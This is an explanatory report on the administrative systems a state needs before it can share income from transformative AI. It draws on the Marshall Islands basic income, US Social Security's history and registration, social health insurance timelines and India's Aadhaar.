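# Which systems for sharing income must be built before transformative AI, and in what order

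## What a state needs before it can share out income from AI

Most households in rich countries live on wages, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund largely by taxing wages. Artificial intelligence (AI) may take over much of the work people are now paid to do. Economists, politicians and technology executives have proposed several ways for governments to replace the lost income, and they argue mostly about how much to pay and who should fund it. They say less about administration, though every proposal depends on it.

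If a parliament votes to pay every adult a fixed sum each month, the office that has to make the payments may still lack a complete list of adults, bank details for many of the people it knows about, and new money to send.

President Hilda Heine of the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state with about 43,000 citizens, promised a universal payment by October 2024, according to *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* (Evans, 2026). The first money went out only in late November 2025. *Enrā week in RMI* (Johnson) reports that the social security office, which runs the scheme, had enrolled 33,119 people by the end of September. Others were still queuing to register, some without a birth certificate or social security number, so the office stopped taking applications until January and told latecomers to expect their money from the February round. Everyone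 on the list got $201.92. About 60 per cent of the payments went into bank accounts and the rest went out as paper cheques.

The government had the advantage of not needing to design or collect a new tax, because a trust fund under its military-access agreement with the United States covers the cost, about $30 million a year.

### How AI could break the link between work and income

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models the strongest version, in which machines do every economically valuable task better than people and without human help. Output in the model is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human cognitive work, and G combines human and AI thinking into a single input.

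In the model by Growiec and colleagues, labour's share of national income depends on whether AI can replace people in every essential task. If it can, labour's share falls towards zero as AI grows, and the share going to owners of physical capital rises towards one. If even a fraction of the essential tasks still needs a person, workers move into those tasks, their scarcity pushes up their pay, and labour keeps a lasting share. The researchers deliberately leave market structure and people's preferences unspecified, so the model gives the direction of change but not its timing.

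A fall in labour's share of income matters because capital is distributed far more unequally than the ability to work. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients (0 means everyone has the same, 1 means one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If income became as concentrated as shareholdings, most people would receive very little of it without some public scheme.

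### Existing benefits and the new proposals

Governments already have several ways of deciding who gets money, and each requires different information. Social insurance pays people who have contributed. According to the glossary of the *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* (2024) from the ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, the contributions are made before the misfortune, go into a common pool and, for employees, usually come from both worker and employer. Officials therefore need a record of past work. Means-tested assistance goes to people who prove that their income or assets fall below a threshold, so officials must check current earnings, savings and often the rest of the household. A universal payment, strictly speaking, depends only on residence. The ILO notes that people also use the term for benefits that go to a whole category without a means test, such as all children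 or everyone above a certain age.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes four main proposals for sharing income from AI. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. Universal basic services would make necessities free, going beyond the Nordic welfare states to include food and housing. Universal basic capital gives each person income-earning assets, such as a stake in an index fund or in AI companies, perhaps with limits on selling. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the assets and distributes what they earn.

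Trammell and Ho focus mainly on how much control over capital each scheme gives citizens, but they mention in a note that Alaska's fund pays dividends while Norway's helps pay for public services. This difference matters to administrators because a wealth fund only provides the money. The state still needs a payment system or a set of public services to get the benefit to anyone.

The Marshall Islands had been paying a basic income for ten months when Growiec and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no country had permanently adopted one. The payment is small, at roughly $800 a year, but it goes to every resident citizen, including children, without a means test or work requirement. Santens, who writes as an advocate, describes it as permanent in *The Marshall Islands Just Quietly Implemented the First National Universal Basic Income*.

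### The jobs that someone has to do

Whichever proposal a parliament picks, officials have to know who lives in the country, reach them, work out how much each person should get, raise the income or own its source, correct mistakes, and keep the system legal and able to last.

Basic income would make only part of this work easier, although its supporters sometimes treat most of it as trivial because there is one rate and no test. *Exploring Universal Basic Income*, a World Bank guide (Gentilini, Grosh and colleagues, 2020), goes through the steps of delivery. Nobody has to assess need, and each person registers once, with little more than proof of identity, payment details and perhaps proof of residence. But the register has to list everyone in the population individually, whereas existing ones typically list households, and the state must make far more payments. The guide's delivery chapter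 leaves open whether a universal payment would cost less to run, because the savings on tests might not cover the cost of serving so many more people.

*A disarmingly simple idea* (2012), a summary by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) of work by Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton, lists three bottlenecks in administering a basic income: a complete list of claimants, payment routes that reach all of them, and oversight. In a later article, which BIEN also summarises, De Wispelaere and Stirton examine two arguments and find both insufficient: that technology will make the administration easy, and that a basic income could not be harder to run than conditional benefits.

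Oversight is the least obvious bottleneck. Basic income is meant to spare people from monitoring, so the office that pays it will not find out when recipients die unless it is linked to a good register of deaths. Where no such register exists, Gentilini and colleagues suggest that people might have to appear in person, say every five years below the age of 65 and every year above 75. These checks stop some wrong payments, but they also cut off some entitled people who miss their appointments.

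Even if everyone receives the same payment, the law has to tie the amount to a measure such as national output or income from capital because, as Growiec and colleagues point out, a fixed cash sum would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. A personal stake in the capital stock grows without any such rule. In the Marshall Islands, politics has affected the amount. The Marianas Business Journal reports that the May 2026 payment was 25 per cent higher than the March payment because Heine had pushed for more while fuel and food prices were soaring.

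Lawfulness matters from the first day because a list of everyone, with a way to find and pay each person, can also be used to track people. Gentilini and colleagues warn that governments could use identity data to discriminate against marginalised groups.

| Job | Basic income | Basic services | Basic capital | Sovereign wealth fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know who is there | Every person | Enough to plan and to check residence | Every person, as an owner | Every person, if it pays dividends |
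| Reach them | Regular payments | Staff and buildings within reach | Accounts that can hold assets | Regular payments, if it pays dividends |
| Work out how much each gets | One or two rates and an index | Need, case by case | Equal stakes | A payout rule |
| Raise or own the income | Tax each year, or draw on a fund | Tax each year, or draw on a fund | Acquire assets first | Acquire assets first |
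| Correct mistakes | Missed, double and posthumous payments | Wrongful refusals, poor service | Wrong ownership records | Payment errors, if it pays dividends |
| Keep it lawful and lasting | Protection from cuts | Protection from cuts | Limits on selling | Limits on withdrawals |

Basic income, basic capital and a dividend-paying fund need almost the same list of people. They differ in how soon money is available, because a tax can start bringing in revenue while a fund is still small.

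### Why employers are the weak point

Rich countries already do most of these jobs for most of their people, but their heavy reliance on employers to do the work is a problem.

A payroll office withholds income tax and social contributions before paying the worker. It also reports each person's wage to the state, and a benefit office later uses that wage to decide whether the person qualifies for unemployment benefit and how much to pay. In the United States, the employer often provides health insurance as well.

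Across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, social contributions made up an average of 25.5 per cent of tax revenue in 2023, and personal income tax another 23.7 per cent (*Revenue Statistics 2025*, OECD, 2025). Pay from employment was the main source of that income tax in all 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) broke it down, although in most of them its share had fallen since 2011 as income from capital and self-employment grew. Employers withhold income tax in 93 per cent of the jurisdictions covered by *Tax Administration 2025* (OECD, 2025). In the 27 jurisdictions that could supply figures, employers and other third parties withheld an average of 87 per cent of personal income tax in 2022. The figure for 2023 is 78.5 per cent, but the survey question had changed and the OECD advises caution in interpreting the result.

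When an American office worker loses her job to software, the treasury stops receiving the tax and contributions that her employer used to send. Her state can probably pay her unemployment benefit for a while, because it has her recent wages on file. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that claimants need sufficient earnings spread over a period of, generally, 12 months. If she finds no other work, she will have fewer and fewer recent wages on file, and eventually none. If her health insurance came with the job, she may be able to keep it by paying her employer's share as well as her own, a cost that a commentary in the Miami Herald calls potentially catastrophic for the unemployed. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* therefore calls for health benefits that people can take with them.

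Someone who never gets hired has no earnings record. Fortune reports that recent graduates and people returning from parental leave are already less likely to qualify for unemployment benefit because they lack the required earnings.

Social insurance can routinely handle one person losing a job. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues that if millions lost their jobs at once, claims on its funds would rise while contributions fell. Recessions do the same on a smaller scale, but they end, and governments can borrow until jobs come back. If the jobs do not come back, their loss weakens revenue, records and (in the United States) health cover when the state most needs them.

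Revenue, records and cover need not weaken at the same speed. Revenue depends on the total wage bill, whereas records and cover depend on the number of people in jobs. Suppose AI takes over many tasks but the rest still need people, as in the milder case that Growiec and colleagues describe, and pay in those jobs rises. A country might then collect nearly as much tax as before from far fewer workers, and still lose track of the people who had dropped off the payrolls. It would be much better off than if it had lost the revenue too, but it would still have to register those people.

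A country is also less exposed if some of its taxes and benefits do not run through payrolls. Value added tax, a tax on sales, supplies just over a fifth of OECD revenue and is not collected through payrolls, although it would raise less if people lost their wages and spent less. Where medical cover depends only on residence, people keep it when they lose their jobs. Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, above all the elderly. This is good evidence that a state can pay people who do not work, but weaker evidence that it could keep paying them if few others worked either, because today's workers supply so much of the money.

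### Lead time and lock-in

Lead time is the time from the decision to build something until it works for nearly everyone it is meant for. In the Marshall Islands it began before October 2024, the date Heine had first promised. The November 2025 payment was for about 77 per cent of citizens, and by late May 2026 the money was going to more than 40,000 people, or over 90 per cent. The lead time was therefore at least 19 months, in a country with the population of a small town and the finance already in place. Some of the delay may have been political rather than administrative, but either kind would hold up a government waiting to pay people.

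Lock-in occurs when an early design choice makes later alternatives difficult or politically impossible. American unemployment insurance is an example. States fund it through payroll taxes on traditional employers, so, as Equitable Growth notes, it leaves out independent contractors, including many who find work through apps. To include them, a state would have to decide who pays the contributions when there is no employer and who reports the earnings. Firms that hire contractors have also built their businesses around not paying these contributions.

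Because forecasters disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, lead time and lock-in give governments conflicting reasons about when to start. A long lead time is a reason to start early, because a government that waits for mass unemployment before beginning a two-year job will be two years late. Strong lock-in is a reason to wait, or at least to build something a later parliament can alter, because starting early means choosing a system before anyone knows what kind of AI economy it will have to serve. A list of individuals is fairly safe to start early because several of the proposals can use the same one, but a benefit formula is riskier because people who have planned their lives around it will resist any change that leaves them with less.

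## Estimating how long each part takes to build

Past programmes took from five months to more than a century to build. Much of that range comes from different definitions of when a programme is finished.

### Four clocks

Each of these clocks starts on the day a programme becomes law:

- *Law to first contribution* runs until the state collects the first money earmarked for the programme.
- *Law to first regular payment* runs until people start receiving the benefit itself, leaving aside one-off sums.
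- *Law to half covered* runs until the programme takes in half the people it could in principle serve.
- *Law to nearly everyone covered* runs until it takes in roughly 85 per cent or more, since few schemes ever reach 100.

How long US Social Security, the federal retirement pension, took to build depends on which milestone you count. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act on 14 August 1935. According to the Social Security Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the government collected the first payroll taxes in January 1937, about 17 months later, and paid the first monthly pensions in January 1940. In between, it paid only lump sums. The scheme covered about half of American workers from the outset, but it took until 1957, 22 years after the Act, to cover nine out of ten.

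In a contributory scheme, "covered" means that a worker is building up a right to a benefit, but a 30-year-old who joined Social Security in 1937 would not have reached its pension age of 65 until the 1970s. For a government replacing wages that people have already lost, the time until benefits can be paid matters more than the time until contributions begin, so only people who could draw the benefit should count as covered.

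All four timelines also leave out the work done before the law passed. Roosevelt's planning committee began in June 1934 and had a bill ready the following January (DeWitt 2010, *The Development of Social Security in America*). It could draw on the examples of more than 20 countries that already had social insurance. A government without such models, or without a committee already at work, should add a year or so to the American figures.

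The table applies the clocks to nine programmes. Its coverage figures come from *Coverage Extension Under Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance* (Waldman, 1961), a government survey, for Social Security, and from *Reaching universal coverage via social health insurance* (Carrin and James, 2004), a discussion paper for the World Health Organization (WHO), for health insurance. The figures are shares of different groups: the whole population for health insurance, people in paid work for Social Security, and people aged 65 and over for Medicare, the US health insurance for older people. The last two columns therefore allow only rough comparisons. A dash marks a step that does not apply or has no firm comparable date.

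| Programme | Law | First contribution | First regular payment or cover | Half covered | Nearly everyone covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German sickness insurance | June 1883 | December 1884 (18 months) | December 1884 (18 months) | 1930 (47 years) | 1988 (105 years) |
| German pensions | June 1889 | January 1891 (18 months) | 1891 (about 18 months) | – | – |
| British old-age pensions | August 1908 | None required | January 1909 (5 months) | – | – |
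| British national insurance | December 1911 | July 1912 (7 months) | January 1913 (13 months) | – | – |
| US Social Security | August 1935 | January 1937 (17 months) | January 1940 (4 years 5 months) | From the start | 1957 (22 years) |
| US Medicare | July 1965 | January 1966 (5 months) | July 1966 (11 months) | July 1966 (11 months) | July 1966 (11 months) |
| Japanese health insurance | 1922 | – | – | By 1945 (at most 23 years) | 1961 (39 years) |
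| South Korean health insurance | 1963 | 1977, for compulsory members (14 years) | 1977, for compulsory members (14 years) | Between 1977 and 1989 | 1989 (26 years) |
| Costa Rican health insurance | 1941 | – | – | Between 1966 and 1978 (25 to 37 years) | About 1990 (49 years) |

Most of the programs with a firm launch date started within 18 months of their law being passed. The exceptions are Social Security's monthly pension and South Korea's insurance, which was voluntary for its first 14 years and covered at most 0.2 per cent of the population during that time. Near-complete coverage took at least 22 years in every program except Medicare, which aimed to cover a much narrower group.

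### Where the 70-year average comes from

Carrin and James studied eight countries that had built universal health cover through social insurance. They counted the years from each country's first health insurance law to the last law needed to cover everyone. By their count, Germany took 127 years, Belgium 118, Israel 84, Austria 79, Luxembourg 72, Japan 36, South Korea 26 and Costa Rica 20, and the average was 70. In *Social health insurance* (2004), a report to its executive board, WHO noted that none of the same eight countries had needed less than 20 years, but it expected newcomers to be quicker because they could learn from the earlier cases.

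The German figure contains an error, since the paper dates the transition from 1854 to 1988, which is 134 years. Correcting it only moves the average to 71. A more serious problem is that the starting point varies from country to country.

Germany's count starts with a law that covered only miners. It would be 105 years if it started in 1883, when Chancellor Otto von Bismarck's government made insurance compulsory for a wider set of occupations. Belgium's count starts in 1851, when the state only recognised voluntary funds. Belgium did not make insurance compulsory for salaried workers until 1944, and it passed the last law extending coverage 25 years later. South Korea's count is only 12 years if it starts when insurance first became compulsory. Israel's count starts with a fund that some farm workers founded in 1911, rather than with a law.

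The counts also stop at very different levels of coverage. Israel's stops in 1995, when a law made insurance compulsory, but 96 per cent of the population already had it, so most of the country was covered well before then. Costa Rica's stops in 1961, when a law promised universal cover and only 17 per cent of the population had any. Parliament allowed ten years to reach everyone, but almost three decades later coverage was about 85 per cent. Carrin and James acknowledge that the 20-year figure for Costa Rica marks when the country adopted the principle of universal cover, not when it achieved it.

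Seventy years is therefore a poor forecast for a government that sets out to cover everyone. Belgium, which took 25 years, and South Korea, which took 12, are closer comparisons. Germany took 105 years, which shows that making coverage compulsory for some occupations does not guarantee that the rest will follow soon.

Countries that started later also finished faster. Belgium and Germany began in the 1850s and needed well over a century, while Japan and South Korea began in the twentieth century and needed less than 40 years. Some of this difference is probably due to learning, as WHO supposed, but some of it arises because the sample includes only countries that had finished by 2004, when the paper was written. A country that passed its first law in 1963 and then took 70 years would finish in 2033, too late to be included. The pattern may therefore overstate how quickly a country starting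 now would finish.

The sample also omits two kinds of country, and these omissions bias it in different directions. Countries that started and gave up have no final law, and so no finishing date, and leaving them out makes the typical attempt look more successful than it was. Carrin and James also excluded countries that fund health care from general taxation, which may have been able to cover everyone sooner. The table above has the first problem too, because it includes only programmes that lasted.

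The eight histories are also a weak guide to a rich country in 2026, because all eight countries were still fairly poor when they began. Carrin and James put German output per person at about $2,200 in 1883 and South Korean income per person at about $1,000 in 1977, though the two figures do not seem to be on the same price basis. The paper lists six things that speed up the transition: higher incomes, more people in formal jobs, a population concentrated in towns, skilled administrators, social solidarity and a government willing to push. South Korea had several of these at once. Its income per person more than quadrupled between 1977 and 1989, and its urban share rose from 37 per cent in 1966 to 57 per cent in 1980. Eight countries are too few to estimate how many years each factor saved.

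### Why launches outrun coverage

Fast launches usually used an existing organisation, which partly explains their speed. Britain paid its 1909 pensions at post offices, which already handled money in every town. Medicare could use the records of the Social Security Administration, which by 1966 had been sending monthly cheques to older Americans for 26 years. Bismarck's sickness insurance relied partly on voluntary relief funds. Carrin and James cite the view that, through these funds, staff had already learned to run insurance and officials had learned to regulate it.

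Using an existing organisation saves time only for the people it already reaches. Germany's 1883 sickness insurance law raised coverage only from about 5 per cent of the population to about 10. Medicare used an existing list that already included most of the people it was meant to cover, so it is a better guide to how long it takes to add a benefit to a finished register than to how long it takes to build a register from scratch.

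Simple benefits may help as well, but the evidence is thinner. The British pension was nearly flat, paying five shillings a week to people over 70 and less to those with some other income, so clerks did not have to reconstruct anyone's past wages. But Medicare, which paid hospital and doctors' bills and was far from flat, still started within a year. The flat payment in the Marshall Islands was slow to reach everyone because people still had to be found and given bank accounts. A flat benefit seems to remove the task of working out past wages without shortening the others.

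Contribution records make a clearer difference to build time. Social Security calculated each pension from the worker's total wages in covered jobs, so it had to collect wage reports for some years before it could pay meaningful pensions. The original Act scheduled the first monthly pensions for 1942, and Congress later brought the date forward to 1940. Most of the gap between the first tax and the first pension was therefore deliberate rather than the result of administrative failure.

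The Committee on Economic Security, the cabinet group that drafted Roosevelt's proposals, wrote in January 1935 that only non-contributory pensions could help people who were already old and had no means of support. These people had no time left to contribute, so the Act funded both contributory insurance for the young and means-tested assistance, run by the states, for the old.

Sickness insurance can start paying benefits sooner. In Britain, sickness benefit began about six months after the first contributions, because claims did not depend on decades of earnings. Whether a contribution rule delays payment depends on how much contribution history the benefit formula requires.

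The last of these periods is long mostly because people outside large workplaces are hard to reach. Austria took 40 years to go from covering 7 per cent of its population to covering 60 per cent, then another 35 or so to bring in farmers and civil servants and reach 96 per cent. South Korea started with large firms, making insurance compulsory in companies with at least 500 employees in 1977, 300 in 1979, 100 in 1981 and 16 in 1983. It added the rural self-employed in 1988 and the urban self-employed in 1989. Smaller firms had less paperwork to build on, and the self-employed had no employer to provide it.

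Japan does not easily fit this explanation. In 1938 it set up a separate scheme for farmers, the self-employed and people in small companies, based on local mutual associations with a century of history. Carrin and James credit the scheme, which was voluntary at first, with a large part in raising coverage from 2 per cent of the population to 51 per cent. Farmers come last when the state collects through payrolls, but Japan had found another way to collect from them.

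### The workers the 1935 Act left out

The US record is the best one for studying the slow part of the process, because the hearings survive and historians have debated them for decades. The Social Security Act of 1935 limited old-age insurance to employees in industry and commerce, leaving out the self-employed, public employees, the staff of charities, farm labourers and domestic servants. The exclusion of the last two groups mattered most for racial equality. *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers* (DeWitt, 2010) cites 1930 census figures showing that 65 per cent of Black workers were in agriculture or domestic and personal service, compared with 27 per cent of white workers.

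DeWitt, a historian employed by the Social Security Administration, argues that Congress left farm and domestic workers out of the 1935 Social Security Act because the tax would have been hard to collect. The planning committee's experts had advised excluding both groups, at least for the early years, because they worked for scattered small employers who often kept no accounts and paid partly in food and lodging. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins and the relief administrator Harry Hopkins overruled the experts, and the bill sent to Congress covered both groups. Then, on 5 February 1935, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau surprised his colleagues by telling the House Ways and Means Committee that his department might be unable to collect the tax. The committee removed both groups with almost no dissent.

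Morgenthau sounds less decided in the transcripts than in DeWitt's summary. In the Social Security Administration's *Statements Giving Reasons Why Certain Groups Were Excluded From Social Security Act*, he tells the committee that he personally hopes these workers can come in and is not recommending anyone's exclusion, but that his tax officials "have not been smart enough yet" to find a way of collecting from them. Abraham Epstein, a campaigner for social insurance who thought the bill too timid in other respects, was blunter, predicting that collecting from farmers and servants would cost twice what it brought in and that the waste would turn the country against the whole programme.

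The political scientist Ira Katznelson defends the racial explanation in History News Network's *The Blindness of Colorblindness*. He accepts that Morgenthau's worries were technical, but points out that the White House bill had included both groups and that they were dropped in committees with Southern chairmen. By his count, 17 of the 33 members shaping the bill came from states with legal segregation. He adds that Congress left the same workers out of the period's other main labour laws, including the minimum wage, each time because Southerners insisted. Robert Lieberman takes a similar view in *Shifting the Color Line* (2001), which traces racial distinctions in American welfare's structure back to these years.

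DeWitt disputes the count, finding only 10 Southerners among 39 members of the two committees. The two men define the South differently, and their totals also differ. More importantly, they disagree about what Southern politicians were objecting to. Katznelson cites Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia, who feared that the bill would interfere with the South's control over what he called "the Negro question". DeWitt replies that Byrd and his allies were attacking a different part of the Act, the means-tested assistance, which would have given poor people cash at once. A pension payable decades later, to people who had kept working, was much less of a threat to planters who wanted cheap labour.

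DeWitt has the better evidence on the narrow question of who proposed the exclusion. Experts recommended it before any Southern committee saw the bill, and it also excluded millions of white workers. Evidence from other countries supports him too. *Left Out* (2016), a study of the parallel exclusion from unemployment insurance, found that no compulsory unemployment insurance scheme before 1935 had covered both farm and domestic workers at the start. In *Delineating Agriculture and Industry*, Rader (2023) traces the exclusion of farm workers from New Deal programmes partly to 1933 laws, supported by many farm interests, that put farming and industry under separate rules.

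This evidence doesn't settle why Congress so easily accepted the exclusion that the Treasury requested. Legislators who gained from a racial hierarchy had no need to argue for it themselves, so their silence is consistent with both explanations. Covering farm and domestic workers was possible. British health insurance had covered domestic servants since 1912, with employers sticking stamps on a card to prove they had paid, and Britain extended unemployment insurance to farm workers in 1936. The American planners had studied stamps and rejected them as complicated and open to fraud. Congress still allowed stamps in the Act, but the Treasury decided against them in 1936. The administrative difficulty was real, but how hard officials tried to overcome it was partly a political decision.

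Charles Houston, who testified for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, agreed that enforcing a payroll tax on farm, domestic and casual workers would use up nearly all the money it raised, but he drew a different conclusion. He wanted Congress to drop the contributory scheme and pay a single federal benefit to everyone who qualified, whatever their job. The Act partly supports his view that the obstacle was collecting from these workers rather than paying them, because its means-tested pensions, which required no contributions, were open to farm and domestic workers in need.

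Representative John McCormack of Massachusetts warned at the hearing that it would be hard to add the missing workers later, and it took 15 years to begin adding them. From January 1951 the scheme covered about 650,000 farm labourers and 950,000 domestic workers, according to Waldman, but only those who worked regularly for one employer. A domestic worker, for example, had to work at least 24 days for the same household in a quarter and earn $50 there. *Old-Age and Survivors Insurance* (1950), an article in the Social Security Administration's bulletin, estimated that 2 million farm and domestic workers still did not work regularly enough to qualify. Congress loosened the rules in 1954, bringing in another 850,000 farm labourers, 150,000 domestic workers and about 2.5 million self-employed farmers.

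DeWitt overstates the 1954 changes in describing them as completing the coverage of farm and domestic workers. *Old-Age and Survivors Insurance*, the bulletin's article on those changes, still lists people who earned too little from any one employer among the main groups not covered. By June 1957 the law covered 90 per cent of people in paid work, but Waldman puts the share taking part at 86 per cent, because some groups, such as state employees, could join only if their employers or colleagues agreed.

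To run the expansion, the Social Security Administration increased its staff from 12,000 to 25,000 during the 1950s. Robert Ball, who led the work, called the extension to farm workers one of the toughest things the agency had ever undertaken. Covering domestic workers was even harder, because many households and their employees preferred cash without deductions. In 1993, more than four decades after the law first covered such jobs, tax officials estimated that only about 500,000 of the several million employers of domestic workers were complying with it.

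## Registering everyone who is to be paid

To pay everyone, an office needs a list that includes each person once, with enough detail to tell people apart and find them. Between November 1936 and June 1937, the United States used paper forms and punched cards to list about 30 million workers for its new Social Security pensions. Officials could go so fast partly because they did not look for people without employers or ask anyone for proof of identity, both of which a universal payment would require.

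### How the United States numbered its workers

The Social Security Board, which ran the scheme, briefly considered recording wages by name instead of by number, using dates of birth and mothers' maiden names to distinguish people with the same name. Cronin (1985) recounts in *Fifty Years of Operations in the Social Security Administration* that staff then looked in the Washington phone book and found 33 John Smiths.

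In November 1935 the Board settled on an identifier of three letters and five digits. The US Employment Service objected because it had already given all-digit numbers to about 12 million people, most of them unemployed. Only two companies made tabulating machines that could handle letters, and the government had taken both to court under competition law. The Board switched to nine digits and planned to use two of them to show age. It dropped that plan when its staff concluded that many workers would lie about their age because employers were reluctant to hire older people. Correcting the false ages later would cancel any saving. The final number had three digits for the region, two for a batch and four for the person's place in that batch.

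The Board also turned down a metal token, which would have outlasted a paper card and let employers stamp the number onto their records. Its official reason was that there was no time to make enough tokens by January 1937. But newspapers in New York and Chicago had also run front-page pictures of metal discs on chains, and many people thought "dog tags" for workers went too far. The Board rejected fingerprints because they reminded the public of criminals, and photographs because they cost too much and would soon be out of date.

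Finding someone to carry out the registration was harder than designing the number. According to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history in the Social Security Administration's bulletin, the Employment Service and the Census Bureau both refused, the latter because it had promised people that it would use their answers only for statistics. The Board then planned to open 600 offices of its own by November 1936, but at the end of September its pensions bureau still had only 164 employees. That month the Post Office, with 45,000 offices and more than 350,000 staff, agreed to do the work. It went as follows:

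1. Letter carriers listed the employers on their routes, about 2.4 million in all.
2. From 16 November the post offices sent each employer a form asking how many people worked there.
3. From 24 November they delivered that number of application forms, and employers handed them out.
4. Workers gave the completed forms to their employer, union or letter carrier, or returned them to the post office themselves.
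5. Clerks typed each worker's details onto a form with a number already printed on it, detached the card for the worker and sent the rest to Baltimore. *The "First" Social Security Number (SSN) Issued Through Local Post Offices* puts the number of post offices that did this typing at 1,074.

By 22 December, 28 days after the first workers' forms went out, more than 22 million had come back.

Cronin gives some 30 million Social Security numbers issued by the end of June 1937, while *The Story of the Social Security Number* gives 35 million by July, at a cost of $5.7 million. The lower figure is more plausible. Cronin's annual table shows 37.1 million numbers issued in 1936 and 1937 together, and the Board's own offices issued 1.9 million in July 1937 alone, so a total of 35 million by the end of June would leave almost none for August through December. With either total, each number cost less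 than 20 cents.

The 28 days also followed 15 months of preparation. A Senate filibuster held up the Board's money for three and a half months, and in mid-March 1936 the pensions bureau had five employees. A government that already had a design, a budget and an agreement with a body like the Post Office could avoid much of that delay.

The Board still had to record what each worker earned. After rejecting stamps in favour of payroll reports from employers, it invited 90 equipment companies to propose a system. Of the three finalists, Burroughs and Monroe offered manual bookkeeping and International Business Machines (IBM) offered punched cards. The running costs were so close that the Board disregarded them and chose punched cards, because a mechanised system could adapt better to new procedures and a growing workload.

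Corson (1938), in *Administering Old-Age Insurance*, put the cost of keeping each account at under 25 cents a year. Corson ran the pensions bureau, so he had reason to present it well, but he also reported that employers were slow to start. The bureau had only 4.5 million reports of individual wages two months after the first reporting period closed, and 35 million two months after the second. Many small firms had never had to keep accurate wage records, which a flat-rate payment would not require.

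### What the quick registration left for later

The 1935 Act left out about 40 per cent of the working population, and at first these workers could not get a number. Within months the bureau was issuing numbers to anyone who applied. By then, state unemployment offices had begun using them to identify workers, and some employers preferred to hire people who already had one.

People who had no reason to apply for a Social Security number stayed off the list until another programme required one. Medicare brought in the remaining over-65s from 1965. A 1972 law extended numbers to anyone applying for a federal benefit, and from 1986 parents needed one for each child over five they claimed on a tax return. In 1987 the Social Security Administration began a trial in three states that let parents request a number when they registered a birth, and by the end of 1991 it had agreements with 45 states.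 The list had started with workers, and it took 55 years before most people were added at birth.

Identity checks came late too. In 1936 the Board saw no compelling reason to verify what applicants wrote, and it wanted a simple form so that people would cooperate. The agency first asked for proof of identity in 1971, only from new applicants aged 55 or over, and extended the rule to all applicants in 1978. Other bodies were already relying on the number by 1971. A presidential order of 1943 told federal agencies to use it in any new system of personal accounts, the tax service adopted it in 1962, and a 1970 law made banks collect it from their customers.

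Some workers applied for another Social Security number each time they changed jobs, or because they thought that more numbers were better. Corson cites sample studies that found duplicates for at most 3 or 4 per cent of applicants. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer put a sample card in its wallets showing the real number of an executive's secretary, and by 1943 some 5,755 people were using that number as their own. At the end of 2007 the Social Security Administration knew of more than 4.7 million people with more than one number.

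These weaknesses did limited harm to a pension scheme. A second number brought no money by itself, because the pension depended on wages that an employer had reported, and officials could sort out a muddled record when the worker retired. If the state instead made a monthly payment to everyone on the list, someone with two numbers would be paid twice from the first month. The 1936 registration is therefore good evidence of how fast a state can distribute and collect forms, but a poor guide to how long the same job would take with identity checks.

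Checking identities after people have been registered is expensive. In 1997 the Social Security Administration estimated that replacing the Social Security cards of almost 300 million people with more secure ones, and checking each holder's identity, would cost between $5.1 billion and $10.5 billion, or roughly $17 to $35 a person. It did not replace them, and every card design since 1936 remains valid.

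### Aadhaar and the risk of turning people away

India built its national identity number, Aadhaar, around the check that the Americans had left out. Residents can enrol whether or not they work, and the 12-digit number is linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. India issued the first numbers in September 2010 and passed a billion in April 2016, an average of about 15 million a month, compared with about 4 million in the American registration.

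Officials then began to require the number, or a fingerprint that matched it, before handing over benefits. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran two large experiments on such checks and got quite different results.

The first, *Building State Capacity* (2016), tested a forerunner of Aadhaar-based payments in the state of Andhra Pradesh. The state was introducing biometric smartcards for collecting pensions and wages from a public works programme, and the researchers randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, received them. In the subdistricts that went first, workers got their wages sooner, and leakage from the works programme (money that leaves the treasury but never reaches the worker) fell by about 41 per cent. The researchers found no sign that the cards had made it harder to take part, and the state had kept paying people who did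 not yet have one.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) tested Aadhaar itself, in a food ration scheme with 15 million beneficiaries in the state of Jharkhand. Again the researchers randomised where the fingerprint requirement came first. The requirement alone did not reduce leakage, and people who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their rations received 10 per cent less. When the state later used the electronic records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount that genuine beneficiaries received.

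A fingerprint check can stop one person from collecting in another's name, but it can't stop a shopkeeper from giving the right customer too little. It also turns away anyone whose record is incomplete. Together, the experiments support enrolling people first, and refusing payment to those without a fingerprint match only after nearly everyone has had a chance to get one.

### Choosing what kind of register to build

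A list of workers is easier to start than a list of residents, because employers can hand out the forms and workers have a reason to fill them in. But it suits a payment meant to replace wages poorly, because it leaves out people without jobs, and it will leave out more people as jobs disappear. A list of residents would suit any of the universal schemes, but officials have to decide what counts as living in the country and then find people whom no employer can identify.

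It is harder to decide how many uses the number should have. A number with one purpose is quick to design and less useful to a thief, while a general identity number spreads its cost over many services and lets them recognise the same person. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, warns in *Managing digital identity* (2026) that each added purpose makes a system harder to design and deliver. It also says the US Social Security number became a frequent target for fraud because so many databases store it.

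The American case suggests that a government may not be able to keep a number to one purpose even if it wants to. A Social Security Administration task force advised caution about wider uses in 1971, but Congress kept adding them for decades. It would be safer to design any universal number on the assumption that others will adopt it. Austria gives each sector of government a different token for the same person, so officials cannot use the tokens to combine that person's records. India now lets people generate temporary tokens to use instead of their Aadhaar number. Such tokens are much easier to include at the start than to add once thousands of databases hold the original number.

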